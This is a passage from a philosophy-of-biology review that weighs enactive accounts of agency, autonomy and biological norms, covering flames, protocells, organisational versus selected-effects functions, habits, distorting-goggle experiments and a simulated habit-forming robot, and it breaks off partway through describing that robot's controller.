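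Fulda mainly objects that organisational accounts of agency, among which he includes the 2009 definition, place agency among physical causes without showing that it explains anything. He proposes to identify agents by their flexible pursuit of goals, and then to use their closed organisation to explain how they do this. Clause 2.2 supports his objection, because it depends only on the actual effect of a change, not on what the system would have done if its needs had been different.

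In their commentary, Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the interaction compensate for deviations from a norm, and that both the norm and the compensation come from within. The tremor would fail this requirement because it doesn't compensate for anything, but the requirement isn't in the definition.

In another respect, clause 2.2 is too strict. When a heron strikes at a fish and misses, the strike doesn't help keep the heron alive. Under a literal reading of the definition, the heron is then not an agent with respect to that strike, although the point of the normativity condition was that actions can fail. The 2005 definition handles this better, because it describes a capacity that needn't work every time. One could also read clause 2.2 as covering kinds of change that usually help, so that a missed strike would count because strikes often feed herons. One would then have to say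 which kind a given movement belongs to, which is hard for a mutant bacterium that always swims towards a sugar it can't use.

The table excludes such bacteria because it requires chemotaxis to depend on metabolism. Later writers are less careful. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient a widely accepted example of agency that satisfies the definition. But the best-studied response of *E. coli* doesn't depend on what the cell needs at the time. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that they don't know how to classify such cases, where behaviour is adaptive but its mechanism operates independently of the rest of the organism, as in a reflex.

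### Modulation and the choice of variables

Barandiaran and colleagues also concede that the difference between modulating a coupling and merely being coupled is often up to the modeller. The organism with a store of fuel can illustrate this. Suppose that fuel enters through pores in its membrane, that *E* is the concentration of fuel outside, and that *p* measures how open the pores are. If the organism uses 1 unit a minute, its store *S* changes at the rate

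d*S*/d*t* = *pE* − 1.

When *E* is 10 and *p* is 0.08, the organism takes in 0.8 units a minute and its store shrinks. When the store drops below 4, the pores open wider, which raises *p* to 0.12 and the intake to 1.2. One modeller treats *p* as a parameter, so she says that the organism modulates its coupling with the environment. Another gives *p* its own equation and treats it as a third variable alongside *S* and *E*. He predicts the same fuel levels, but he describes three variables that affect one another, not an organism that modulates its coupling.

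The intake is *pE*, so it changes when the organism changes *p* or when the environment changes *E*. The reply that the pores are part of the organism therefore doesn't show an asymmetry unless it also explains why changing *p* is different from changing *E*.

Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff, can't be turned into ordinary variables. This may be true, but the environment can change such constraints too. If the edge crumbles, the person standing on it also goes from solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the environment "typically" doesn't change these constraints, but an environment that contains other agents often does, as in the example of the kitten's mother.

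They suggest that connecting interactional asymmetry with regulation by norms may solve the problem. This seems right, because the pores open when the organism is short of fuel, whereas no need of the cliff's explains why it crumbles. But then asymmetry is no longer a separate condition, since we can identify it only after establishing whose norms regulate the interaction.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of the definition depends on such choices. They split the third condition into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, which gives four parts:

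- **Boundary.** A person who wields a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller puts in it.
- **Goal.** One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

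Their second argument is the difficulty that Barandiaran and colleagues had conceded. The others are less damaging to the enactive account. Abel and colleagues consider only a system's inputs and outputs, and many goals can indeed fit the same behaviour. But the 2009 definition derives norms from what a system needs to continue, and a broken thermostat doesn't need the room to be at 20 degrees. Similarly, a scientist can find out whether the stick belongs to the closed network by checking whether it depends on the person for its existence, which it normally doesn't.

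Some researchers have tried to measure the asymmetry. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) uses integrated information, which is roughly the degree to which a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. In its simplest model, the agent and the environment influence each other equally, but only the agent's components also influence one another. The agent alone was more integrated than the two together when their coupling was weak, at least near the point where the model's behaviour changes abruptly, but less integrated when the coupling was strong. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) also found that an agent with two regions could stay highly integrated across a range of environments. These measures can help locate a boundary, but the researchers decided beforehand which components could regulate themselves.

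Barandiaran and colleagues say that an ideal definition would let a scientist take a model with unlabelled variables and find, almost automatically, the system, its norms and whether it is an agent. Nobody can do this yet. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), McGregor objected in 2016 that the definition was hard to formalise, and preferred to let an observer interpret systems by attributing beliefs and desires to them. This approach makes the theory easier to apply but gives up on norms that hold without an observer.

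### Whether every living thing is an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They reason that living systems meet the definition when their conditions require them to regulate their interactions. This supports only the narrower claim that living systems in such conditions are agents, because some living systems may not be in them.

*Buchnera*, a bacterium that depends on its insect host, is an obvious candidate for a living thing that is not an agent, though it may count as one under the weaker clause 2.2 if it ever alters what passes through its membrane in a way that helps it. A descendant that had lost even this ability could be alive without being an agent, and the same may be true of a dormant spore.

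Barandiaran and colleagues argue that every organism must sooner or later regulate its interactions, because it is fragile and always needs matter and energy. This is a plausible generalisation about organisms on Earth, but it doesn't follow from the definition of autonomy, which allows for survival by luck.

### Flames, tornadoes and protocells

The definition may also admit things that aren't alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, group it with Ashby's work as an account that identifies agency with goal-directedness or self-stabilisation. They object that persisting, or returning to a preferred state, is "too permissive" as a sufficient condition. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all do it, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins.

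This is partly unfair to the 2009 definition. A thermostat fails clause 1.1, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly reject norms that come from an observer. A candle flame is harder to exclude. Its heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat, so its processes enable one another and stop without one another. The hot gas also rises and draws in fresh air, and a larger flame draws in more. If this counts as altering the constraints on the flow of air, the flame is an agent. A defender could say that the flame alters only the flow and not the constraints, but this relies on the same distinction between variables and parameters that proved hard to draw.

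López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a stricter condition. For them, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up, and goal-directed if it tends to maintain its own viability. It becomes an agent when its organisation lets it anticipate possible futures and selectively modulate its coupling in response. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) similarly treats modelling as the hallmark of agency, and holds that more complex models make more complex agents.

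Requiring anticipation would exclude the flame and the lucky tremor, but the 2005 definition of adaptivity already does. That definition arguably involves a simple form of anticipation, since a system that responds to a tendency treats its present direction as a sign of where it will end up. It is less clear whether a bacterium anticipates anything when it prolongs a run because the sugar concentration has been rising. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer what they call a provisional list of signs by which experimenters might recognise anticipation.

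Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the conditions and adds a way to exclude the simplest self-maintaining patterns. A tornado is easy to identify and obviously affects its surroundings, but, like a hurricane, it can't respond when conditions change. Neither can Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below. Barandiaran argues that such patterns lack a proper organisation, because an organisation needs distinct parts that contribute in different ways to maintaining the whole. He accepts that the line isn't sharp, and mentions large thunderstorms with distinct parts as an intermediate case.

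His example of a system that does qualify is a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, with three reactions:

1. *A* → *B* + *W*
2. *B* → *C* + *M*
3. *C* + *F* → 2*A*

*F* is food from outside, *W* is waste, and *M* is a molecule that joins the membrane. Each full turn of the cycle uses one *F* and leaves two molecules of *A* where there was one. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst but fast enough to keep the cycle going. This gives the membrane a norm that comes from the rest of the network.

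Barandiaran suggests that the membrane's control of food and waste is a minimal candidate for action, and that swimming towards nutrients is a clearer one. The first suggestion holds only if the membrane's permeability changes with the state of the protocell, because a membrane with fixed permeability might happen to let food in at the right rate without modulating anything.

He also renames the second condition "causal asymmetry" and stresses that agents channel energy into work that helps rebuild the constraints they use to channel it. In 2009, he and his co-authors had decided against appealing to causation and energy because of the gliding bird. The bird needn't be a counterexample to the newer claim, since its metabolism does this kind of work even while the wind carries it. But its metabolism also does this work when a storm blows the bird off course, so the claim helps explain what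 sort of thing can be an agent, but not which of an agent's movements are actions.

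## Whether self-maintenance can be the source of goals and norms

The enactive definition of agency assumes that a system's viability conditions establish norms for it. The argument behind this assumption has five steps:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
2. To keep producing itself, it needs certain conditions, such as a supply of food.
3. What it needs in order to continue is good for it.
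4. What is good for it sets a standard that it can meet or fail to meet, and such a standard is a norm.
5. The standard comes from the organism's own organisation, so the norm is its own.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, which are biology, but critics have attacked each of the other three. The reasoning can seem natural. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a precarious system's existence is "normatively structured", since some trajectories preserve its organisation and others lead to its breakdown, but a flame also has both kinds of trajectory.

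### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame and a hurricane both help maintain the conditions they depend on. The flame's heat draws in fresh air, which supplies the oxygen it needs, and the hurricane's winds speed up the evaporation from warm seawater that feeds it. Yet few people would think that something bad has happened to a hurricane when it reaches land and dies out.

Thompson argued that a bacterium's body couples it to some features of its surroundings and not to others, and that this is why sucrose becomes significant to it. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, reply that a flame also reacts with oxygen and not with argon, that the water in a mug of tea takes up material from the leaves but not from the bag, and that the fabric of a chair responds to the sitter's weight but not to his hair colour. An enactivist could add that the bacterium is also operationally closed,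 but Villalobos and Ward ask why closure and selective coupling should produce a purpose together when neither does so alone.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that the effects of a process in a self-maintaining system help to explain why the process is still there. The reactions in a flame, for example, continue partly because they keep the temperature high enough for burning. We can therefore legitimately explain why such a process is there by saying what it does. The system also has to behave in a certain way to continue existing, and they take this requirement to be the source of its norms.

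They accept that flames and hurricanes are closed in this sense, but deny that their parts have functions. On their definition, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
- that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
- the system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

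The heart meets all three conditions, because it keeps the blood circulating, the body maintains it, and other organs contribute in different ways. A flame fails the last condition because its many kinds of molecule all contribute to one overall pattern.

This explains why no part of a flame has a function, but it doesn't answer the critics' question, which is why oxygen isn't good for the flame as a whole. If closure is enough for norms, the flame is subject to a norm. Mossio and colleagues could accept this, but then being subject to a norm would be far less distinctive of life than enactivists think.

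Mossio, with Maël Montévil and others, later developed the account into one based on "closure of constraints". A constraint affects a process without being changed by it over the period that matters, as a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. An organism has closure because its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. A candle's wick is also a constraint, but the flame destroys it instead of maintaining it. So if norms require closure of constraints, the flame has no norms.

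Other cases are less clear. Tree roots can hold a riverbank in place while the bank keeps the river within reach of the roots. Each is a constraint that helps to maintain the other, but things don't seem to go well or badly for the two together. A hurricane also has distinct parts. Storms around its eye lift moist air, and the outflow at the top carries that air away. Garson argues in *Against Organizational Functions* (2017) that organisational accounts are too liberal and that three attempts to avoid this problem fail.

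Physics doesn't provide a suitable narrower criterion either. Rod Swenson proposes that systems take the available path that uses up energy differences fastest, and that this explains the origin of order, including life. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object that for an organism the fastest path would lead to equilibrium with its surroundings, which is death. They also think Swenson's account doesn't yet distinguish purposeful organisms from the currents in a heated liquid.

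Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, compares cells to tornadoes, because both keep their form only through a constant flow of matter. He nevertheless thinks living things have purposes, and borrows a contrast from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Salt dissolves in water and a plant's roots grow towards it, but the roots respond in a way that fits what water does for the plant.

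Adaptivity captures this contrast better than closure does. A flame can't register that it is running out of oxygen and do something about it. An enactivist could therefore require that a system be able to evaluate some of what it encounters before anything counts as good or bad for it. Unknowingly breathing nitrogen would still be bad for a person, since she can evaluate many other things, but nothing would be good or bad for the flame. This requirement gives the right verdicts, but it makes step 3 depend on more than what a system needs to continue.

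### Whether a need can be an ought

Even if organisms differ from flames, one can still ask why continuing to exist should count as good. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, raises this question about the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's theory that a trait has a function only if its effect is good for the organism and that benefit helps to reproduce the trait. Holt argues that this makes persistence the only good, and that the judgement that persistence is good comes from the biologists who ascribe functions rather than from any objective feature of organisms.

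The worry goes back to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. When Mossio and colleagues write that a system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist, the critic takes this "must" to state only a condition for an outcome. In the same sense, a bomb's fuse must be dry if the bomb is to explode, but this doesn't make dryness good for the bomb.

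Norms also have to allow for mistakes. A chess player who moves a bishop straight ahead has broken a rule, but she still exists and can be corrected. If an organism's only norm is to keep producing itself, it can break that norm only by ceasing to exist, and then there is no organism left to be at fault.

Graded failure largely answers this second point, because something can go wrong in an organism without killing it. If a heart valve leaks, some blood flows back and the heart does its job badly, but the person may live for decades. Mossio and colleagues explain such cases by noting that an organism can maintain itself in several ways, which they call regimes of self-maintenance. When a part fails, the organism can sometimes switch to a regime that doesn't need that part. Adaptivity adds failures of regulation, as when an organism starts looking for food too late and comes close to starving.

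Saborido and Moreno base an account of malfunction on similar ideas. They treat health as an evaluative notion with a biological foundation, and hold that "the very fact of life implies the presence of norms". A follower of Hume would dispute this. She could accept every fact about the leaking valve and how it shortens the person's life, and still ask why a shorter life is worse.

The enactivist can say that it is worse for the organism without claiming that anyone ought to care. An antibiotic is bad for the bacterium that causes cholera, but that gives doctors no reason to withhold it. This is enough for step 4 if a norm is a standard of success and failure, but not if a norm has to give someone a reason to act.

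The enactivist also has to explain why the standard is continued existence rather than something else the bacterium tends towards, such as decay. Mossio and colleagues give the best available answer. A bacterium's activity helps to explain why it still exists and has the parts it has, while decay would happen without this activity. Continued existence is therefore not an arbitrary standard. Whether a non-arbitrary standard already deserves the word "good" is partly a decision about how to use the word, and Holt's complaint is fair against anyone who treats it as a further biological discovery.

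### Evolutionary history as a rival source

Even if organisms have norms, those norms might not come from self-maintenance. The main rival is the selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It holds that a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants. Hearts also make sounds that help doctors, but selection didn't favour them for that.

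The theory grew out of Larry Wright's simpler proposal that the function of a thing is *Z* if the thing is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from its being there. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose but passes out from the gas before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but knocking him out is not its function. Requiring a history of selection excludes the leak.

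Selection also explains malfunction, since a heart that can't pump still belongs to a kind that was selected for pumping. But the standard comes from the heart's ancestry, so it isn't the organism's own in the sense of step 5. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard objected that this makes functions epiphenomenal, meaning they don't affect what the organism is currently doing. Mossio and colleagues agree that, on the selected-effects theory, ascribing a function gives no information about how the present system is organised.

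The two sources of norms give different verdicts on several cases.

| Case | Verdict by the individual's self-maintenance | Verdict by past selection |
|---|---|---|
| A heart pumps blood | It does what it should | It does what it should |
| A benign growth happens to press on a leaking blood vessel and stops the bleeding | The growth has a function | The growth has no function |
| Lightning happens to assemble an exact copy of a bacterium, which takes up sugar | Sugar is good for it | No standard applies to it yet |
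| A bird loses weight while feeding its chicks | Feeding them is bad for the bird | Feeding them is what it should do |
| An infected bacterium kills itself before the virus can multiply, which protects its relatives | It does the opposite of what it should | It does what it should |

The example of the copied bacterium supports the view that self-maintenance is the source of norms. The copy would starve without sugar just as the original would, so it seems odd to say that sugar is good for only one of them. Self-production also has to come before selection, as Huffermann notes, because reproduction presupposes individuals that produce themselves. *Life as Plasmas* draws on a definition of life by Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues that includes both self-maintenance and open-ended evolution, but a system can maintain itself without open-ended evolution.

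A bird feeding its chicks is a harder case for the enactivist, because feeding them uses up the parent's reserves instead of helping to maintain the parent. On a literal reading of the 2009 definition of agency, the bird therefore isn't an agent in one of the most purposeful things it does. An enactivist might reply that the bird's habits, like its metabolism, have norms, but she would need a separate account of the norms of habits.

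In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) try to extend the organisational account to reproduction. They argue that parents and offspring can belong to one organisation that maintains itself across generations. Sperm don't help maintain the animal that produces them, but they do help maintain this longer-lasting organisation, as does feeding chicks.

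This reply creates a problem for step 5, because if the organisation that sets the norm is a lineage of birds, the norm no longer comes from the individual bird. The reply also makes the account more like its rival, Millikan's theory. A chick will one day feed its own young partly because its parents fed it, so explaining its behaviour in terms of this longer-lasting organisation requires referring to what earlier birds did. The account still differs from Millikan's in one respect, because a lineage could maintain itself in this way without competing against any other.

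Self-sacrifice is even harder to explain by self-maintenance. Cells in an animal's body often destroy themselves in an orderly process called apoptosis, for example when the tissue between an embryo's fingers disappears. Holt argues that the organisational account can't give this process a function, because it ends the system that carries it out. The embryo may benefit and may also maintain the cell's machinery for dying, but that particular machinery perishes when it works, so its effect can't be what keeps it in existence. An appeal to a larger organism isn't possible for the infected bacterium, which doesn't belong to one.

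Holt's solution follows Craig Delancey's proposal that a trait can function to maintain either the system it belongs to or another system of the same type. This covers apoptosis and parental care, but it means giving up the idea that all biological purposes come from self-maintenance. Holt accepts this and argues that some purposes come from how organisms cooperate and compete.

The selected-effects theory handles these cases easily because it assigns functions to traits. On this theory, the bacterium's self-destruction performed its function, but there is no obvious way to say that this was bad for the bacterium. Enactivists can say so, and they seem right. Selection is therefore best treated as explaining what a mechanism is for, and self-maintenance as explaining what is good for an individual.

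Selected-effects theorists also have to account for things that persist without reproducing. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) explains that, on Millikan's theory, only things that are in some sense reproductions can have functions. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defends a broader theory on which differences in persistence can also give a trait a function. A connection between neurons can then have a function if it survives because of what it does while others disappear. But hard rocks also outlast soft ones, and hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. This requirement excludes rocks lying apart in a field, but it may not exclude pebbles grinding one another down on a beach. Roloff argues against broadening the theory.

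### Doubts from within the tradition

Maturana thought organisms have no purposes, and Varela agreed in the 1970s. Villalobos and Ward think enactivists were wrong to abandon this position for the reasons they gave. They contrast Maturana's "naturalistic" attitude, which explains organisms by the same principles as everything else in nature, with the "existentialist" attitude that enactivists take from Jonas.

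They argue in part that self-determination can't be what gives a cell norms. Thompson wrote that a living cell determines itself, while a bank machine is controlled from outside. Maturana, however, held that every physical system changes according to its own structure. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but how the recorder is built determines what happens next. In this sense the recorder is as self-determining as a cell.

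The other part concerns closure. What an animal senses affects how it moves, and how it moves affects what it senses. Thompson and Maturana both regard this as a loop with no natural starting point. Villalobos and Ward argue that such a loop isn't directed at anything. An observer can describe the animal as directed at its environment, but the environment is itself part of the loop. They compare the loop to a circle, which has no beginning, end or direction, unlike an arrow.

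This is a good objection to deriving purposes from closure, but Villalobos and Ward explicitly leave aside sense-making and adaptivity. On Di Paolo's account, the relevant direction is towards or away from the viability boundary. An organism's store of fuel can rise or fall even though the processes that use it form a loop. Villalobos and Ward could accept this and ask why rising should count as better, but then they would be objecting to step 3 rather than to closure.

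Like Weber and Varela, Di Paolo took over from Jonas the inference from people's own concern for staying alive to a similar concern in other organisms. In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science Reappraising Enactivism's Jonasian Turn* (2016), Villalobos and Ward call this inference anthropomorphic and say that it conflicts with a basic rule of science against unexplained natural purposes. They conclude that enactivists should either drop the inference or propose a different conception of science.

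Commentators defended the enactivists. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* argues that enactivism attempts a scientific justification of purposes, and that it pays too little attention to human experience rather than too much. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* holds that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous in a way that leaves Villalobos and Ward open to the same charge. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label and suggests that one form of anthropomorphism is compatible with today's life sciences.

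The inference is weak because people also have nervous systems, and their concern for their lives might depend on those instead of on metabolism. Someone can defend all five steps without appealing to experience, as Mossio and colleagues in effect do, but she then has no reason to think that the bacterium cares about its survival. Sugar would be good for the bacterium only in the sense that it helps the bacterium continue.

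Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, raises a different difficulty, about how much such a norm can explain. According to Barrett, the norms in *The Embodied Mind* were purely proscriptive, ruling out whatever would destroy the organism without distinguishing among the rest. Weber and Varela later wrote of organisms affirming their own existence, which suggests something more positive. Barrett thinks they left it unclear whether they had gone beyond the earlier view, and that Di Paolo's addition of adaptivity didn't settle this.

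Adaptivity allows for better and worse only when the organism is close enough to its viability boundary. A well-fed dog that chases a ball for an hour is never near its boundary, and the game uses up energy. Chasing the ball is no better than lying still by a purely proscriptive norm, and Barrett argues that it may not even count as behaviour on Di Paolo's definition. Under this theory, an organism that changes for the better has merely restored its viability and happened to improve.

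Barrett worries that adding positive norms, such as growth or enjoyment, seems incompatible with autonomy as enactivists define it, since the system's stable persistence is supposed to be the source of its values. The grounding argument therefore supports a rather narrow set of norms, even if every step is sound.

### Whether norms make a causal difference

If receptors and motor proteins fully explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar, the fact that sugar is good for it may seem to add nothing to the explanation. Froese and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. A process in his brain also makes him climb. If that process is sufficient, his wanting to climb seems to play no part in causing him to do so.

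Many enactivists answer that the organisation of the whole body or brain constrains its parts, and that Sid's intention is part of this organisation. Froese and colleagues reply that the constraints alone then account for the behaviour, and it makes no difference that they serve an end. They propose a "Participation Criterion" for any theory of purpose, which requires that purposeful behaviour differ from behaviour without a purpose in some way that is measurable in principle. The difference also can't lie in a physiological factor that already has a sufficient explanation of its own.

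Froese's irruption theory tries to meet this criterion. Cea (2023), in *On motivating irruptions*, sets out its three axioms: motivations make a difference of their own, nobody can measure how they make it, and the state of the body doesn't fully determine motivated behaviour. Froese derives from these axioms the hypothesis that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. An outside observer would see the effect of a motivation as extra unpredictability in the body.

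Researchers could look for the influence of meaning on what an agent does in the entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the next state of a process is given all its earlier states. A signal that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero, and a series of fair coin tosses has a rate of one bit per toss. Since coins have no motivations, a high entropy rate alone can't show that a motivation is involved. Froese and colleagues predict only that the rate will rise when meaning has more influence, and they describe the proposal as speculative.

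The theory also has to explain why motivated behaviour isn't random. Froese suggests that small indeterminate events grow large enough to affect behaviour, and that the body then responds to them in a way that suits its situation. His preferred model is self-optimisation, in which a network settles into a stable state, is partly reset, and settles again. Because the network learns from the states it has visited, it gradually finds states that satisfy more of its constraints.

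Cea objects that self-optimisation works entirely through the structure and dynamics of the network, and would work equally well without motivations. So the part of the theory that explains why behaviour is appropriate leaves motivations out, which is the fault Froese found in other enactive accounts. Motivations can then contribute only the unpredictability. Cea recommends explanations at several levels, in which motivations have a role that no lower level replaces, and suggests starting with the feeling of being alive. That might help with Sid, but it helps with the bacterium only if the bacterium feels something.

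The Participation Criterion may be too demanding. The temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion, and that motion can be fully explained without mentioning temperature, but nobody concludes that temperature has no effects. If "sugar is good for this bacterium" just means that the bacterium's continued self-production depends on sugar, this fact can also have effects without adding anything to the chemistry. Froese and colleagues think that identifying an end with a physiological process in this way is one step from eliminating ends. They would be right if being good for an organism involved more than this dependence, but the grounding argument doesn't show that it does.

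On this reading, whether a norm makes a difference depends on how the organism works. In metabolism-dependent taxis, the cell's need affects its behaviour directly. *E. coli*, by contrast, swims towards aspartate because aspartate was useful to its ancestors, and swimming towards it helped them survive and reproduce.

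## Habits and skills as sources of norms beyond metabolism

Even if the argument from self-maintenance is sound, it gives norms only for behaviour that affects an organism's survival. People also learn to move around in goggles that swap left and right, walk with their own gait, and keep smoking against their doctors' advice. Someone wearing the goggles who reaches for a cup and grasps empty air has done something badly, even though the goggles don't threaten her metabolism, since she could sit in a chair all day and have her meals brought to her. A smoker who runs out of cigarettes may search for more as persistently as a hungry animal searches for food, even though smoking harms his metabolism.

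Gait is a less clear example, because people tend to walk in whatever way uses the least energy. In 2015, Jessica Selinger and colleagues fitted walkers with leg braces that made their usual step rate more tiring. The walkers moved to a rate that used less energy, even though the difference was small, but many did so only after the researchers had made them try other rates. Metabolism therefore explains much of how people walk, and habit explains some of the rest.

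In the 2005 paper that introduced adaptivity, Di Paolo proposed that self-sustaining patterns of behaviour set norms of their own. An animal can stay alive by behaving in many different ways, so metabolism doesn't determine which one it adopts. Once it has settled into a pattern, it may act to preserve that pattern against disturbances, as it does with its metabolism.

### The goggle studies

Di Paolo's main example came from the Austrian psychologist Ivo Kohler. In the middle of the twentieth century, Kohler and Theodor Erismann had people wear distorting goggles for days or weeks. Some goggles turned the scene upside down and others reversed left and right. The wearers stumbled and reached the wrong way at first, but some eventually rode bicycles. When they took the goggles off, the ordinary world looked wrong for a while.

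Kohler reported that goggle wearers adapted piecemeal. One person in reversing goggles came to see cars on the correct side of the road while the number plates still looked like mirror writing. Di Paolo took this to mean that the wearers were rebuilding particular habits, which they could do only by moving about and using those habits. Since their survival wasn't at stake, he concluded that the standard they were trying to meet came from the habits themselves.

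Richard Held's experiments support the claim about movement. He had people look at one of their hands through a prism that shifted the scene sideways. Those who moved the hand themselves learned to correct for the shift, while those whose hand the apparatus moved showed little or no correction. In 1963, Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel, one walking and the other riding in a basket. Both kittens in a pair saw much the same things, but only the ones that walked later behaved normally on tests such as putting out their paws when lowered towards a surface.

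Other experiments show that active movement isn't always necessary for adaptation. Also in 1963, Hans Wallach and colleagues found that people adapted to a prism after just looking at their own motionless legs. Two years later, Ian Howard and colleagues moved a rod towards people's faces. Through the prism, the rod appeared about to miss, but it touched their lips, and they adapted without moving. Di Paolo could reply that a small sideways shift disrupts much less of a person's life than reversing left and right, and that nobody can learn to cycle in reversing goggles without moving. This seems true, but it limits his claim to complex skills.

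A 1999 study by David Linden and colleagues fits his emphasis on skills better. Four people wore inverting goggles for six to ten days and learned to act competently, but the world never came to look upright to them.

None of these experiments shows that the norm comes from the habits. It could instead come from the wearer's desire to pick up the cup, or her nervous system may have evolved to correct any mismatch between what she sees and what she feels. The second explanation fits Howard's experiment better, because people in it adapted without exercising any habit of reaching.

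### Closure and precariousness in a habit

Enactivists use the word "habit" for a pattern of behaviour that, when exercised, maintains the structures that produce it. *Towards modelling social habits* (Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from Barandiaran's 2008 definition, according to which the stability of the behaviour and the stability of the mechanisms behind it depend on each other.

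When a guitarist practises every day, her playing maintains the connections in her nervous system that guide her fingers and the calluses that let her press the strings without pain. She couldn't play as she does without these connections and calluses. Because the dependence runs both ways, the playing, connections and calluses form an operationally closed set. The guitar is outside this set, as the sugar supply is outside the cell, because her playing depends on the guitar but the guitar doesn't depend on her playing.

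The habit is also precarious if the calluses and connections fade when she stops. Calluses soften within weeks, but in 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker found that people who had learned to steer a marker on a screen lost almost none of their skill after up to two years without practice. Habits therefore vary widely in how precarious they are, and some are barely precarious over the periods researchers have studied.

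It is also unclear whether exercise is enough to maintain a habit. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of exercise", which held that people are more likely to repeat what they have done before. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) describes a computer model built to test whether repetition alone could produce the effects that psychologists associate with habits. But Thorndike largely gave up the law around 1930, after asking people to draw thousands of lines with their eyes closed and without feedback. The lengths they drew most often at the start didn't become more common. Reward or some other feedback may therefore be partly responsible for what the enactive definition attributes to exercise.

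### From sensorimotor environment to sensorimotor agent

In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran build up from single movements to whole ways of life. They distinguish four levels, which a cyclist can illustrate:

1. The **sensorimotor environment** is how her sensations would change with every movement she could make, given her body and surroundings. It includes what she would feel if she turned the handlebars sharply at full speed, even if she never does.
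2. The **sensorimotor habitat** is the range of movements and sensations she actually goes through, which also depends on her nervous system. A beginner's habitat includes a lot of wobbling.
3. A **sensorimotor coordination** is a pattern within the habitat that helps her do something, such as steering slightly to the side she is falling towards.
4. A **sensorimotor scheme** is an organised set of coordinations that she uses regularly because they work by some standard. Turning a corner, for example, combines looking, braking, leaning and straightening up.

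Reversing goggles change the first level immediately. When the wearer turns her head right, the scene slides right instead of left. Her old schemes stop working, and she has to find new ones.

Norms first appear at the fourth level, because a scheme can work well or badly. The book draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children keep adjusting their schemes to restore a balance between what they do and what they encounter. If the cyclist skids on gravel, she brakes earlier next time. But the standard for whether a scheme works well could still come from her metabolism or from a cycling instructor. To find norms that belong to the behaviour itself, Di Paolo and his co-authors look at how schemes support one another.

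Riding to work, for example, keeps up the cyclist's skill in traffic and gives her a reason to mend punctures, and mending punctures lets her keep riding. If every scheme in such a network depends on others and would fade without them, the network is closed and precarious. The book calls such a system a sensorimotor agent, and its capacity to maintain itself through activity is sensorimotor autonomy. A scheme then goes wrong when it undermines the network it belongs to, so the norm is coherence.

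Aguilera's *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems* similarly extends autonomy to an agent's behaviour and contrasts this with the material self-production of cells and organisms. The extension makes closure harder to establish. If the cyclist stops mending punctures, for instance, she can pay someone else to do it. Many schemes make others easier without being necessary for them, which would be a contextual effect under Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure. A scientist who drew arrows only for enabling conditions might find a rather sparse network in most people's lives.

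### A simulated robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulated robot whose habits could maintain themselves. They compare its controller to a field of grass, where people wear a path by walking and the path leads others to walk the same way. At any moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings make up its sensorimotor state, with each quantity scaled to run from 0 to 1. The controller works as follows:

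1. As the robot moves, the controller creates nodes. Each node records a sensorimotor state and how that state was changing at the time. The controller adds a node only where there aren't already enough nearby.
2. Each node has a weight *w*, which starts at 0 and changes at the rate d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*d*. Here *d* measures closeness. It is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and falls towards 0 as the robot moves away from it.
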